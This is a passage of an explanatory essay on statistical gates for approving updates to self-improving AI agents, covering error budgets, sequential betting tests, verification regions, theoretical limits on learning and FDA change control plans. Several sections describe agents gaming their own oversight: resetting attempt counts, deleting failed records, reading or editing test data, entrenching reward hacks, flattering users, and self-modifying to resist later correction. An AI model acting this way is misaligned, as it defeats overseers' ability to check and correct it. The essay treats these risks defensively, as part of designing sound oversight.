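0.05 × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/K − 1/(K + 1))] = 0.05 × [1 − 1/(K + 1)].

Everything between the first and last terms cancels, so the total approaches 0.05 without exceeding it. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it also stays within 5%. This holds even if earlier results influence which candidates the agent proposes later, provided each test is valid given everything that came before it.

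### How many results does that take?

Score each pair +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the candidate's gain in success rate. A standard limit on how far such averages can stray by chance, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of pairs:

n = 2(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / g².

Here g is the true gain, α is the level of the test and β is the chance of missing the gain. For a gain of 0.05 and 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of accepting the candidate, β is 0.1. At the first attempt, α is 0.025 and

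n = 2(√3.69 + √2.30)² / 0.0025,

or about 9,500 pairs. At the tenth attempt, the stricter level raises this to about 14,700. Automatic tests could supply that many results quickly. But if people had to audit both versions at 20 minutes per result, even the first attempt would take one person about three years.

The formula is cautious because it makes no assumption about how often the two versions' results differ. If one version succeeds where the other fails on only 10% of tasks, an ordinary paired test needs roughly 420 pairs at the first attempt and 840 at the tenth to detect the same gain with the same power. An operator can therefore save a lot of work by choosing a test that suits the data, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

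The size of the gain matters even more, because halving it quadruples the number of pairs needed. If an update improves the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, the cautious formula requires about 23.6 million pairs, which makes testing every five hours unrealistic for most measures. An operator could instead test the combined result of 50 such updates, which would take about ten days to accumulate at Cursor's pace and have an expected gain of 5 points.

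This conflicts with learning from live data. If users keep the incumbent for those ten days, the candidate has to learn from data produced by an increasingly different version, which Cursor tries to avoid. But if users get each update immediately, the test no longer protects them from the intermediate versions. An operator might compromise by giving the developing candidate to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the incumbent until the test is complete.

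### What SGM's experiments found

In current experiments, SGM prevents false acceptances, but simpler tests sometimes prevent them just as well and accept more improvements.

In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a program chose how many intervals to use when calculating integrals numerically. With only the quick screen, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that didn't improve the program, compared with none under SGM. Zero errors in 2,000 runs is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.19%.

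| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

SGM raised the final success rate by less than two percentage points over screening, but used about 8.9 times as many paired results. Testing each candidate at the same 5% level, without a lifetime budget, did as well as SGM with slightly less work. When the calculation had to be ten times more precise, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same success rate as SGM with less than a third as many paired results.

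A second set of simulations tested SGM under harder conditions, with 40 rounds per run and candidates that could help, harm or make no difference. SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for a simpler rule that applied a 5% test to every candidate. But SGM ended with lower utility in all four settings. Where the best available gains were small, its final utility was about 0.03, against about 0.12 for the simpler rule, because it accepted only a quarter as many improvements.

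Almost all the errors that SGM avoided involved accepting changes that had no effect. The simpler test accepted a harmful change in at most one of the 2,000 runs in each setting, so SGM gave up real improvements mainly to avoid harmless changes. That would be a poor trade if the measured score covers everything the operator cares about, but it makes more sense if a change that doesn't affect the score could do damage elsewhere.

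Some missed improvements are unavoidable. In these simulations, a test could use at most 512 results. For a gain of 0.10, SGM's test had a 28.7% chance of accepting the candidate at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the smaller level used for the tenth attempt. A better test could raise the 4.6%, but no test with the same limits could raise it above 14.6%. Whether the shrinking levels must eventually stop an agent from changing is a separate question.

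The developers also used the gate while training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 image categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three branches at different learning rates and tested the best one. Each test used 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images.

The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where the incumbent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the incumbent was right. Its gain of 11.9 percentage points easily passed the gate, and it became the incumbent for the second round. The next candidate had looked 0.43 points better during development, but in the test the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. A later check on separate images put it 0.04 points ahead, which suggests that rejecting it lost little.

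Each test took about half a minute, while training took roughly four hours, so the gate added little time when correct labels already existed. But two attempts are too few to show how SGM performs over a product's lifetime, and a plain 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate. Drawing a new sample of images after freezing each candidate keeps the test valid for that pool, even when some images appear in both rounds, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on images from elsewhere.

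### Looking at the results before the test is over

An operator who fixes the number of pairs in advance may use thousands more than necessary on a candidate that is obviously good. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they look convincing can use fewer pairs, but with an ordinary test it makes a false positive more likely. Suppose an operator runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result. If the versions are equally good, the chance of finding a difference rises from 5% to about 19%.

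A betting test stays valid no matter how often the operator checks the results. ZayxShawn's test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and uses only tasks where the candidate and the old version get different results. On each of these tasks, it bets half the stake that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or more wins if there are any losses.

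If neither version is better, wins and losses are equally likely and the bet is fair, since 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. If 1,000 people each start with $1 and play this game, they will still have $1,000 in total on average, whenever each person decides to stop. On average, no more than 50 of them can leave with $20 or more, so the chance that a candidate that is no better ever reaches the threshold is at most 5%. The same reasoning works for any threshold. At SGM's levels, the stake would have to reach 40 on the first attempt, which takes 10 straight wins, and 2,200 on the tenth, which takes 19.

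The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can detect. If the gate bets half its money each time, the money tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 55% is better than the incumbent, but the gate will usually lose almost all its money before accepting it. Smaller bets let the gate detect smaller improvements, but they need more results to reach the threshold.

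ZayxShawn tried the betting test on models that had one real improvement available among many useless or harmful changes. In five runs at each of two model sizes, the test accepted only the real improvement. Accepting every version that scored higher produced false acceptances 30% to 42% of the time. For the larger model, accuracy rose by an average of 74 points with the test and 54 without it, but results without it varied too much for five runs to establish the difference in averages. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well as the betting test here because the improvement was so large.

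The 5% guarantee in these experiments applied separately to each candidate, so false acceptances could add up over many decisions. The experiments also reused the same 40 test questions in each round, so later candidates could adapt to them. The betting test allows repeated checks as new results arrive, but it doesn't correct for reusing questions.

Sengupta combined repeated checking with a lifetime error budget in a coding agent that edits its instructions and working limits around a fixed model. The gate compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain that is meant to hold no matter how often the results are checked. It accepts an edit if the bound, after a correction for changing data, is no worse than a small permitted loss. If the operator sets the permitted loss above zero, small losses over many edits could again add up to a gradual decline.

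The results show that a single comparison can mislead. On 52 programming tasks, the agent solved 29 with every learning method turned off and 36 with only the gate turned on, the highest score of any version. But the gate had accepted no edits, so both runs used the same configuration and the seven extra tasks were due to chance. An operator who kept the higher-scoring version would have recorded a large improvement that didn't exist. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system's runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, and all the other methods combined took 7. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gate helps an agent improve.

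### When an update changes its own test data

These tests all use past results to predict how a version will perform later. That prediction can fail because the world changes or because the update changes how people behave. If a coding assistant becomes more reliable, programmers might review its edits less carefully and so keep more bad ones. A comparison using data from last month, when they were more careful, would not show this problem.

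Feng and colleagues' BAC policy handled ordinary changes well as long as the better version stayed better. But in one simulation, candidates were worse than the incumbent on average and looked better only at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.2% without any updates.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) later proposed a gate that adjusts its own strictness. It runs several approval rules side by side and shifts weight toward those with lower losses by multiplying each rule's weight by exp(−λ × loss) after each round. A larger λ makes the weights adapt faster. With λ = 1.6, close to the value used in the simulations, if two rules start with equal weight and one has a loss 0.2 higher in each of ten rounds, it ends with 4% of the other's weight.

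The gate can also abstain from making a prediction for a fixed penalty, for example by leaving a case to a doctor. If the data change by no more than a set amount between rounds, the average loss stays below this penalty plus a margin. The penalty has to reflect the actual loss from abstaining. Composer's clarifying questions are an example of what can happen when an agent can avoid a difficult task without a penalty.

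In one of Feng's simulations, the data changed every time an ordinary test approved an update, so each new version immediately did worse than abstaining. The ordinary test did badly there but well when the data stayed stable, while a more cautious rule did the reverse. In all four simulations, a gate that could choose among 12 rules did at least as well as the best of the four fixed rules.

In a test on real data, Feng trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict how many stars each reviewer had given. Without updates, its average error grew from 0.85 stars to 1.15 by 2018. On ten years of hospital records, approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with around 0.08 for the adaptive gate and repeated tests. Approving everything happened to be safe in that case, but nobody could have known this in advance. The adaptive gate also needs correct answers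 for a sample of cases in every round, which a coding product may not have until hidden bugs are found.

Sengupta's gate instead measures how far an edit moves the distribution of rewards, multiplies that distance by a sensitivity factor ε, and subtracts the result from the lower bound on the gain. If the bound is 0.03 and the rewards have moved by 0.10, the corrected bound is 0.01 when ε is 0.2 and −0.01 when ε is 0.4. A gate that permits no loss would accept the edit in the first case and reject it in the second. But the operator has to choose ε, and Sengupta knows of no way to estimate it during use that comes with a guarantee. Nobody has proved that the whole combination keeps the lifetime error rate within its budget.

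A live trial can measure some of these effects directly. A user can't react naturally to two versions of the same edit, so the operator has to assign users at random and compare groups, which usually takes more data than pairing. Keeping a small group on the old version for several weeks after a launch would also reveal slower changes in behaviour, such as less careful reviewing, but that group would miss some of the benefit if the update is good.

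### Keep the gate out of the agent's reach

The lifetime limit of 5% is guaranteed only if the agent can't alter the test. If an agent could reset its recorded number of attempts, every candidate would be tested at the first attempt's level of 2.5%. After 40 useless candidates, the chance that at least one had passed could be about 64%, even though the record still showed a limit of 5%. Deleting failed attempts from the record would have a similar effect.

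The test data need the same protection. An agent that can read the tasks may learn their answers, as some agents did when they had access to old evaluation files. An agent that can edit the results can pass without improving. Even accept-or-reject decisions reveal a little about the test, and hundreds of them on the same questions can lead an agent to candidates that do well on those questions and little else.

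An operator should therefore keep the confirmation data, the gate's code and the budget record on a system that the agent and its training program cannot access. The gate can test a frozen candidate and return a decision without revealing individual answers. The record should be append-only, so that nobody can remove a failed attempt, and the operator should reserve the budget before drawing the test data. If the operator changes the test, the new test needs its own justification, because restarting the budget would allow another 5% chance of error.

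Some systems already partly maintain this separation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent can edit its instructions and tools, but the model and evaluator stay fixed. Sengupta's coding agent writes its own tests from a bug report and uses them to guide its work. The benchmark's hidden tests run only on the finished answer, so a mistake in the agent's own tests can waste its effort but can't raise the final score.

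### A precise test of the wrong thing

Even a perfectly protected gate can test only the measure its operators chose. In the coding example from the start, an update raised the acceptance rate by 0.2 while the intended reward fell. Even under the cautious formula, about 590 pairs are enough to detect a gain that large at the first attempt with 90% power, so the gate would probably accept the update, and collecting more pairs would only make that mistake more likely.

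OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness, since users did prefer the flattering version. SGM's error budget limits only the chance of accepting a candidate that doesn't improve the chosen measure, so an accepted candidate could still do serious harm by another measure, or in rare cases that barely affect the average.

Auditing the edits would help, but only if the operator counts the ones with hidden bugs. In the coding example, the number of sound edits also rose, from 16 to 18, so a gate that counted only those could still approve the update, even though the number of edits with hidden bugs rose from 4 to 12.

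*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses a rule that tests benefit and damage separately. The rule accepts a change only if the lower bound on its gain reaches a set minimum and the upper bound on its damage stays below a set maximum. For the coding assistant, damage could mean the share of requests that end with a hidden bug in the user's code. In the example, that share rises from 4% to 12%. Auditing about 180 requests for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, if the auditors could find the bugs. Ruling out rarer damage would take many more audits.

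## Can a gate keep total risk bounded without bringing learning to a halt?

A gate that rejects every candidate never lets a bad change through, but the agent stops improving. A lifetime error budget moves a gate closer to rejecting everything, because each test is stricter than the last and rejects more good changes. Whether an operator can keep the total risk finite and still accept improvements indefinitely depends mostly on how much information the gate can get about each change.

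### Two conditions that are hard to meet together

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies an agent that proposes one change after another to its own weights. At proposal n, δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate for which

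δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The finite total limits how many unsafe changes the gate accepts, on average, over the agent's whole life. The infinite total means the gate never stops accepting safe changes, as long as the agent keeps proposing them.

Suppose the gate is a classifier, which gives each change a score based on some of its features and accepts those above a threshold. Safe changes tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Their separation is the distance between their average scores, in standard deviations. Raising the threshold blocks more unsafe changes and more safe ones too, and a standard inequality limits how good the exchange can be:

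TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β.

C and β depend on how much the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap, and β is below 1. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same variance and their means are one standard deviation apart, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are valid values. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in 1,000 can then accept at most 2.72 × 0.001^(2/3), or about 2.7%, of safe ones.

Scrivens applies this inequality to power-law risk schedules, in which δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, and proves that the sum of TPRₙ must then be finite. The Statistical Gödel Machine's budget, 0.05/[k(k + 1)] at attempt k, is a schedule of this kind with p = 2. If a gate with a separation of 1 used those levels as its δ, the inequality would limit TPR at attempt k to 0.37/k^(4/3). These limits add up to about 1.3, so the gate would accept at most about 1.3 safe changes on average, even if every proposal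 were safe and the agent ran forever.

The paper lists several exceptions. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n ln² n), its total is still finite, but the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. The result also doesn't apply if the features perfectly separate safe from unsafe changes, or if designers restrict the agent in advance to changes that don't overlap in this way. It may not apply if the agent chooses from a discrete set of changes. So the theorem doesn't show that the two conditions are always incompatible, and the finite version is more useful for a real product.

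### From a thousand proposals to a million

For N proposals and a total budget B, the best classifier spreads the budget evenly, so that δ = B/N each time. With bell-shaped scores and separation Δ, its true positive rates add up to

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take 1,000 proposals, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1. Then δ is 0.001 and Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09. Adding the separation gives −2.09, and Φ(−2.09) is about 0.018, so the gate accepts 18 safe changes if all 1,000 are safe.

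| Proposals | Safe changes accepted | Share of safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.33% |
| 100,000 | 54.8 | 0.055% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 0.0087% |

A thousand times as many proposals bring fewer than five times as many improvements. At one update every five hours, the same formula allows about 21 accepted changes if the budget has to last a year and about 37 over ten years. Unlike the theorem about infinite sequences, this ceiling holds however the budget is divided.

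### Rarer dangers and better evidence

The ceiling is less severe than it looks, for two reasons that Scrivens doesn't work through. The calculations below apply the paper's formula to new cases.

One reason is that δ is conditional on an unsafe proposal. A budget of 1 means one unsafe acceptance on average only if every proposal is unsafe. If most are safe, the operator can allow a higher δ and still expect to let only one unsafe change through. For 1,000 proposals and a separation of 1:

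| Share of proposals that are unsafe | Allowed δ | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 15 of 500 |
| 10% | 1% | 83 of 900 |
| 1% | 10% | 385 of 990 |

If only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the gate can accept everything. But the operator has to know the share of proposals that are unsafe, and that share can change suddenly. Once an agent has found a reward hack, most of its updates may reinforce it, and a gate that relied on unsafe updates being rare would accept many of them.

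The other reason is that an operator can collect more evidence. Averaging 25 independent observations of a change cuts the noise to a fifth, which raises the separation from 1 to 5. At the error rate of one in a million used above, the gate then accepts Φ(−4.75 + 5) ≈ 60% of safe changes, or about 600,000 in a million instead of 87.

This extra evidence can grow slowly. To keep accepting half of all safe changes, the gate needs about 10 observations per change at an error rate of one in a thousand, 23 at one in a million and 36 at one in a billion. An operator who adds observations even this slowly can meet both of Scrivens's conditions with a power-law schedule. The theorem rules this out only because it assumes a fixed overlap between safe and unsafe changes.

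The observations have to be independent, though, and relevant to safety. Running the same test suite 25 times won't reveal a fault that the suite doesn't cover.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three simulated robot tasks. Raising the separation from 0.09 to 5 would take about 3,000 independent observations. In a simpler navigation task, all 18 classifiers that Scrivens tried failed the two conditions. One of them, a neural network, classified its training examples perfectly, but on new changes its δ added up to 52 and its TPR to only 66.

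Those experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifiers were given only a controller's weights or summaries of them, while most gates that inspect a candidate would also run it. When Scrivens let three other gates run the complete safety test, two made no false acceptances and still accepted safe changes. This is unsurprising, since the same test defined safety, but it shows that the overlap came from the information the classifiers were given. Many of the classifiers also kept a fixed threshold. Any constant error rate above zero adds up to an infinite total over endless updates, so these classifiers would have failed the first condition however accurate they were.

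### When the error budget runs low

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about their gate in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely when the candidate is a real improvement as when it is not. A test at level αₖ then accepts a real improvement with probability at most Cαₖ. Over all attempts, the average number of real improvements the gate accepts is at most C times the lifetime budget.

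For example, suppose each test uses 50 results, every result is a win or a loss, and no candidate's average gain exceeds 0.1. C is then 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With a budget of 0.05, the gate will accept at most about six changes on average, however long it runs. Even a slowly shrinking schedule doesn't help here, though it can when scores are bell-shaped, because an extreme score can then be arbitrarily strong evidence.

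Wu and colleagues conclude that a gate with a lifetime budget must eventually stop accepting changes if the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed limit. Their result doesn't cover gates without such a limit, and it doesn't predict when acceptances will end. For their simulations, with up to 512 results per test, the general bound on C is 2⁵¹², far too large to be informative.

The loss of power still begins early. SGM's chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 falls to 4.6% by the tenth attempt and 1.0% by the fortieth, at which point no test limited to 512 results could exceed 4.0%. Feng, Emerson and Simon found the same loss of approval power, which statisticians call alpha-death, in their work on medical software.

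Using more results in each successive test would prevent this. To have a 50% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10, the best test needs about 380 results at the first attempt, 1,600 at the fortieth and 2,800 at the thousandth. If the operator tests a batch of updates every ten days, the thousandth attempt is 27 years away. Collecting this many results is practical when they come from automatic tests, but much less so when people have to audit each one.

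An operator could also drop the lifetime limit, as PACE does. ZayxShawn tried a method that adjusts for repeated testing and found it so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. But if an update were proposed every five hours and none were real improvements, PACE's 5% limit per candidate could allow nearly 90 useless or harmful changes a year.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) studies how gates let agents delete redundant safeguards. In one test environment, spreading the error budget over successive versions removed most of the risk of false acceptance but also most of the small real gains. In another, it helped little because deleting the safeguard really improved the measured score.

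### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens concludes that gates should verify changes instead of classifying them. The simplest verifier starts from a version that has passed a safety test on a fixed set of situations. Its margin m is how far it stayed from failure in the worst of them, for example the closest that a robot came to an obstacle. The operator also needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. The gate then accepts any version whose weights lie within a distance

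r = m/L

of the tested one. Its behaviour can differ by less than L × r = m, so it can't reach the obstacle. If L is correct, the gate makes no false acceptances in those situations.

In the navigation task, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes offered to it and made no mistakes, and each check took 0.01 milliseconds instead of the 410 needed for a full test. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. A typical change of that larger size would be at a distance of about 20 times r, and the verifier accepts practically none of them. So when Scrivens compares hundreds of thousands of verified changes with 87 classified ones, the two counts cover changes of very different sizes. Moving the controller as far as the safe region allows in a useful direction improved it by about 3%.

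Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 added weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the region passed, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Eight of 100 changes outside the region failed.

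This is weak support for the formula. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated L of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the starting weight vector. If any of the eight failures lay less than 97 away, the estimate of L was too low, and the cap, not the proof, kept the accepted changes safe. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model flatters its users or hides bugs.

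An agent can move further from its starting version by chaining: it tests a version near the edge of the safe region, then draws a new region around that version. This saves many tests, but the reliability of each new region depends on the test at its centre. In the navigation task, ten such steps improved performance by about 10%, but the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. In a robot task with obstacles, one of five runs had 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. Scrivens also used chaining while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model had no failures when the safety test used 10 prompts, but with 50 prompts it failed 20 of 49 tests and was still failing at the end of the run.

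*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a safe region differently. It looks for the largest box of weights in which every version of the model provably meets a chosen standard on a given task. The training program can then use any data or algorithm, as long as it moves each result back inside the box. The operator must first specify the task, a numerical measure of success and a minimum score, and the current version must already meet that minimum.

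The operator also needs a representative sample of the task and must correct for the sample's limited size. For accuracy, the correction is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of examples and β is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so every version in the box must score at least 93.9% on the sample to guarantee 90% accuracy.

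This method gave useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for classifiers of hate speech and product reviews. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn anything new, because a box containing only the current weights satisfies the definition. The bounds also get looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. If the operator adds a standard for each new task and keeps only the weights that meet all of them, the set of allowed weights can only shrink. A proof-based gate can therefore also halt learning, by leaving too little room to change the weights rather than by using up an error budget.

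*SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning by specifying which actions are safe in a set of known situations. For a coding assistant, someone would have to decide which possible edits to a file are safe, and that is close to the problem the gate was supposed to solve.

### A margin, a cap and a ceiling

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a rule that needs no shrinking budget. Their Two-Gate rule accepts a candidate only if it

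- beats the incumbent on validation data by at least 2ε + τ, and
- belongs to a family of models whose capacity stays below a fixed cap.

Capacity here means the largest number of examples that the family can fit whatever their labels are. Without a cap, an agent that keeps adding features or memory can eventually fit any validation set by chance. With one, the operator can calculate an ε so that, with high probability, no model in the family has a measured error more than ε away from its true error. Write R for true error and R̂ for measured error. For any accepted candidate,

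R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ.

Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. Because ε covers the whole family at once, the chance that the guarantee fails doesn't grow with the number of changes, and the operator can reuse the validation data. The operator must fix the family, the cap and the thresholds before anyone sees that data, and the agent must not be able to weaken the gate.

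The rule also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes. That doesn't meet Scrivens's condition that the number of accepted changes be unlimited, but the agent may have stopped because little was left to gain. On a fixed task with a bounded score, any agent that requires a minimum improvement from each change must eventually stop accepting changes. Scrivens replies that a self-improving system has no natural stopping point. That argument is more convincing when the tasks keep changing, but Wang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the tasks stay the same.

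The main practical problem is that ε can be large. Up to a constant factor, it is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where K is the capacity, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the failure probability. With K = 1,000 and a million examples, ε is about 0.03, so a candidate has to win by more than six percentage points. Large language models have billions of weights, and by this formula the rule would probably block every update that changes all the weights at once. The cap also doesn't restrict an assistant whose architecture never changes, since all its updates already belong to the same family.

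*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* finds a ceiling even when a gate tests gains and damage separately. One of its rules allows a candidate's performance to change by up to d on tasks that the agent already handles, and treats the whole allowance as a possible loss. If Z is the present failure rate and e is the combined measurement error, the rule can't approve further improvements once the agent's average score reaches

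1 − (1 − Z)d − e.

With d = 0.05 and e = 0.03, an agent scored on success or failure stops improving at about 92%. A second rule measures how much each candidate loses on those tasks and can approve improvements beyond that point. Evaluation still takes more test runs as the agent approaches a perfect score: when the remaining gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, the minimum number of runs in the worst case grows about tenfold. For the same reduction, the paper's guarantee for its own method requires about a hundred times as many tasks and a hundred times as many runs on each, or about ten thousand times as many runs in all.

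The same paper gives one of the few measurements of false rejection. Its agents changed the software around a fixed model to solve data-science programming problems. One method produced 96 proposals, and the gate approved 2 of them. Later audits suggested that about 38% had met the target for gains and damage. That estimate is rough (the interval runs from 14% to 65%), but the gate clearly rejected some good changes. In one case from another method, fresh runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. The gate had required proof of a gain of at least 5 points from tasks the agent used to fail, but the 48 validation tasks were enough to prove only 3.8.

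### What a wrong decision costs

An operator can rarely wait for proof, so it helps to compare the expected losses. Suppose a candidate has a probability p of being good. Blocking it for a better test takes T days. During that time users miss an improvement of g percentage points a day, and if the world is shifting, the incumbent falls behind by a further s points each day. Allowing a bad candidate costs h points a day for the D days until rollback, plus any lasting damage I:

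loss from blocking = p × [gT + sT(T + 1)/2]

loss from allowing = (1 − p) × [hD + I].

Take p = 0.8, g = 2, T = 10, h = 5 and D = 5. s is 0.3 in a shifting world, and I is 100 point-days where rollback can't undo the damage.

| Situation | Loss from blocking | Loss from allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable world, reversible change | 16 | 5 |
| Stable world, lasting damage | 16 | 25 |
| Shifting world, reversible change | 29 | 5 |
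| Shifting world, lasting damage | 29 | 25 |

A reversible change needs little evidence, especially if the incumbent is becoming outdated. If the damage would last and the world is stable, waiting is justified. If the damage would last but the world is shifting, the decision is close, and lowering p from 80% to 75% reverses it. Shifts also tend to lower p, because they make old test results a worse guide. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* accounts for this by subtracting the measured shift in tasks from the gain it guarantees.

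D is often the hardest number to estimate. If a bug takes 30 days to surface, the loss from allowing a reversible change rises from 5 to 30, and blocking becomes the better choice in the stable case. Some changes are also harder to reverse than they look. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent can change itself so that it behaves as before but responds less to later correction. In a small synthetic study, they found that visible performance could stay almost the same while corrections lost much of their effect. Restoring an old checkpoint would undo such a change, but an operator who saw no fault would have no reason to do so.

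Leaving updates ungated is unsafe when the environment changes, even though blocking them has drawbacks. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested agents that revised a credit-screening system after the meaning of its rules changed. With a gate, they made 144 changes in 90 runs with no false acceptances, and missed about 1.9% of the cases they should have flagged, the same as a system that knew the right answers. Without the gate, they adopted 309 harmful changes. In one setting, the ungated agents made 940 excess errors while adapting, compared with 780 for a system that was never updated. Their false alarms fell to the ideal level only because they stopped flagging most of the cases they should have flagged.

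## Who should approve changes to a system already in use?

The gates described so far compare numbers, but people still have to choose the measure, the threshold and the error budget, and decide what happens when a change doesn't fit the test. In most products the developer makes all of these choices alone. Medical device regulators have worked out an alternative, because a faulty update can injure someone, but a full review of every update would delay improvements for patients by months.

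### Approving a plan for changes

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker can then make these changes without a new marketing application for each one.

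FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the current edition (August 2025) keeps the same three.

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the maker expects from it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
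- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

FDA recommends that a maker's plan for updates contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The plan should also state how often updates will happen, whether they will differ between hospitals or patients, and whether software will install them without human review. FDA will consider automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers define limits on their range.

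One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original catches 90% of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained version can go into use if false alarms fall significantly and testing rules out a sensitivity below 88%. But if the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the maker must file a new submission to market it for that purpose, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

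A planned change can also need a new submission if the maker didn't follow the protocol. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. Changes to the device's intended use don't belong in a plan, and changes to the plan generally need FDA's approval. If a maker departs from the plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

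The FDA doesn't review each planned update. The maker runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the records. In effect, the FDA approves the rules that the maker uses to approve each checkpoint. This allows frequent updates, but it depends on the maker applying the pass marks honestly.

The choice of baseline matters here too, as it did in the simulations of repeated medical approvals. Under the most common route to market, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. However, once FDA clears a later submission that includes the changes, the changed version can become the baseline. This makes it harder for devices to get slowly worse between submissions, but they still can over a series of submissions.

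### Two devices with approved plans

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the update with the version that the FDA authorised. The update also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the original model when this information is missing.

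The plan allowed the update to be at most 10 percentage points worse than the original on sensitivity and specificity. Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The original identified 34 of these and the update 37, a gain in sensitivity of 3.6 points with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The update easily met the plan's requirements, but these results don't establish that it is better than the original.

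A margin of 10 points is generous enough to allow a slow decline over several updates. The plan reduces this risk by also requiring every update to meet the original device's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Reusing the same 300 patients is reasonable for one update, but less so for a long series.

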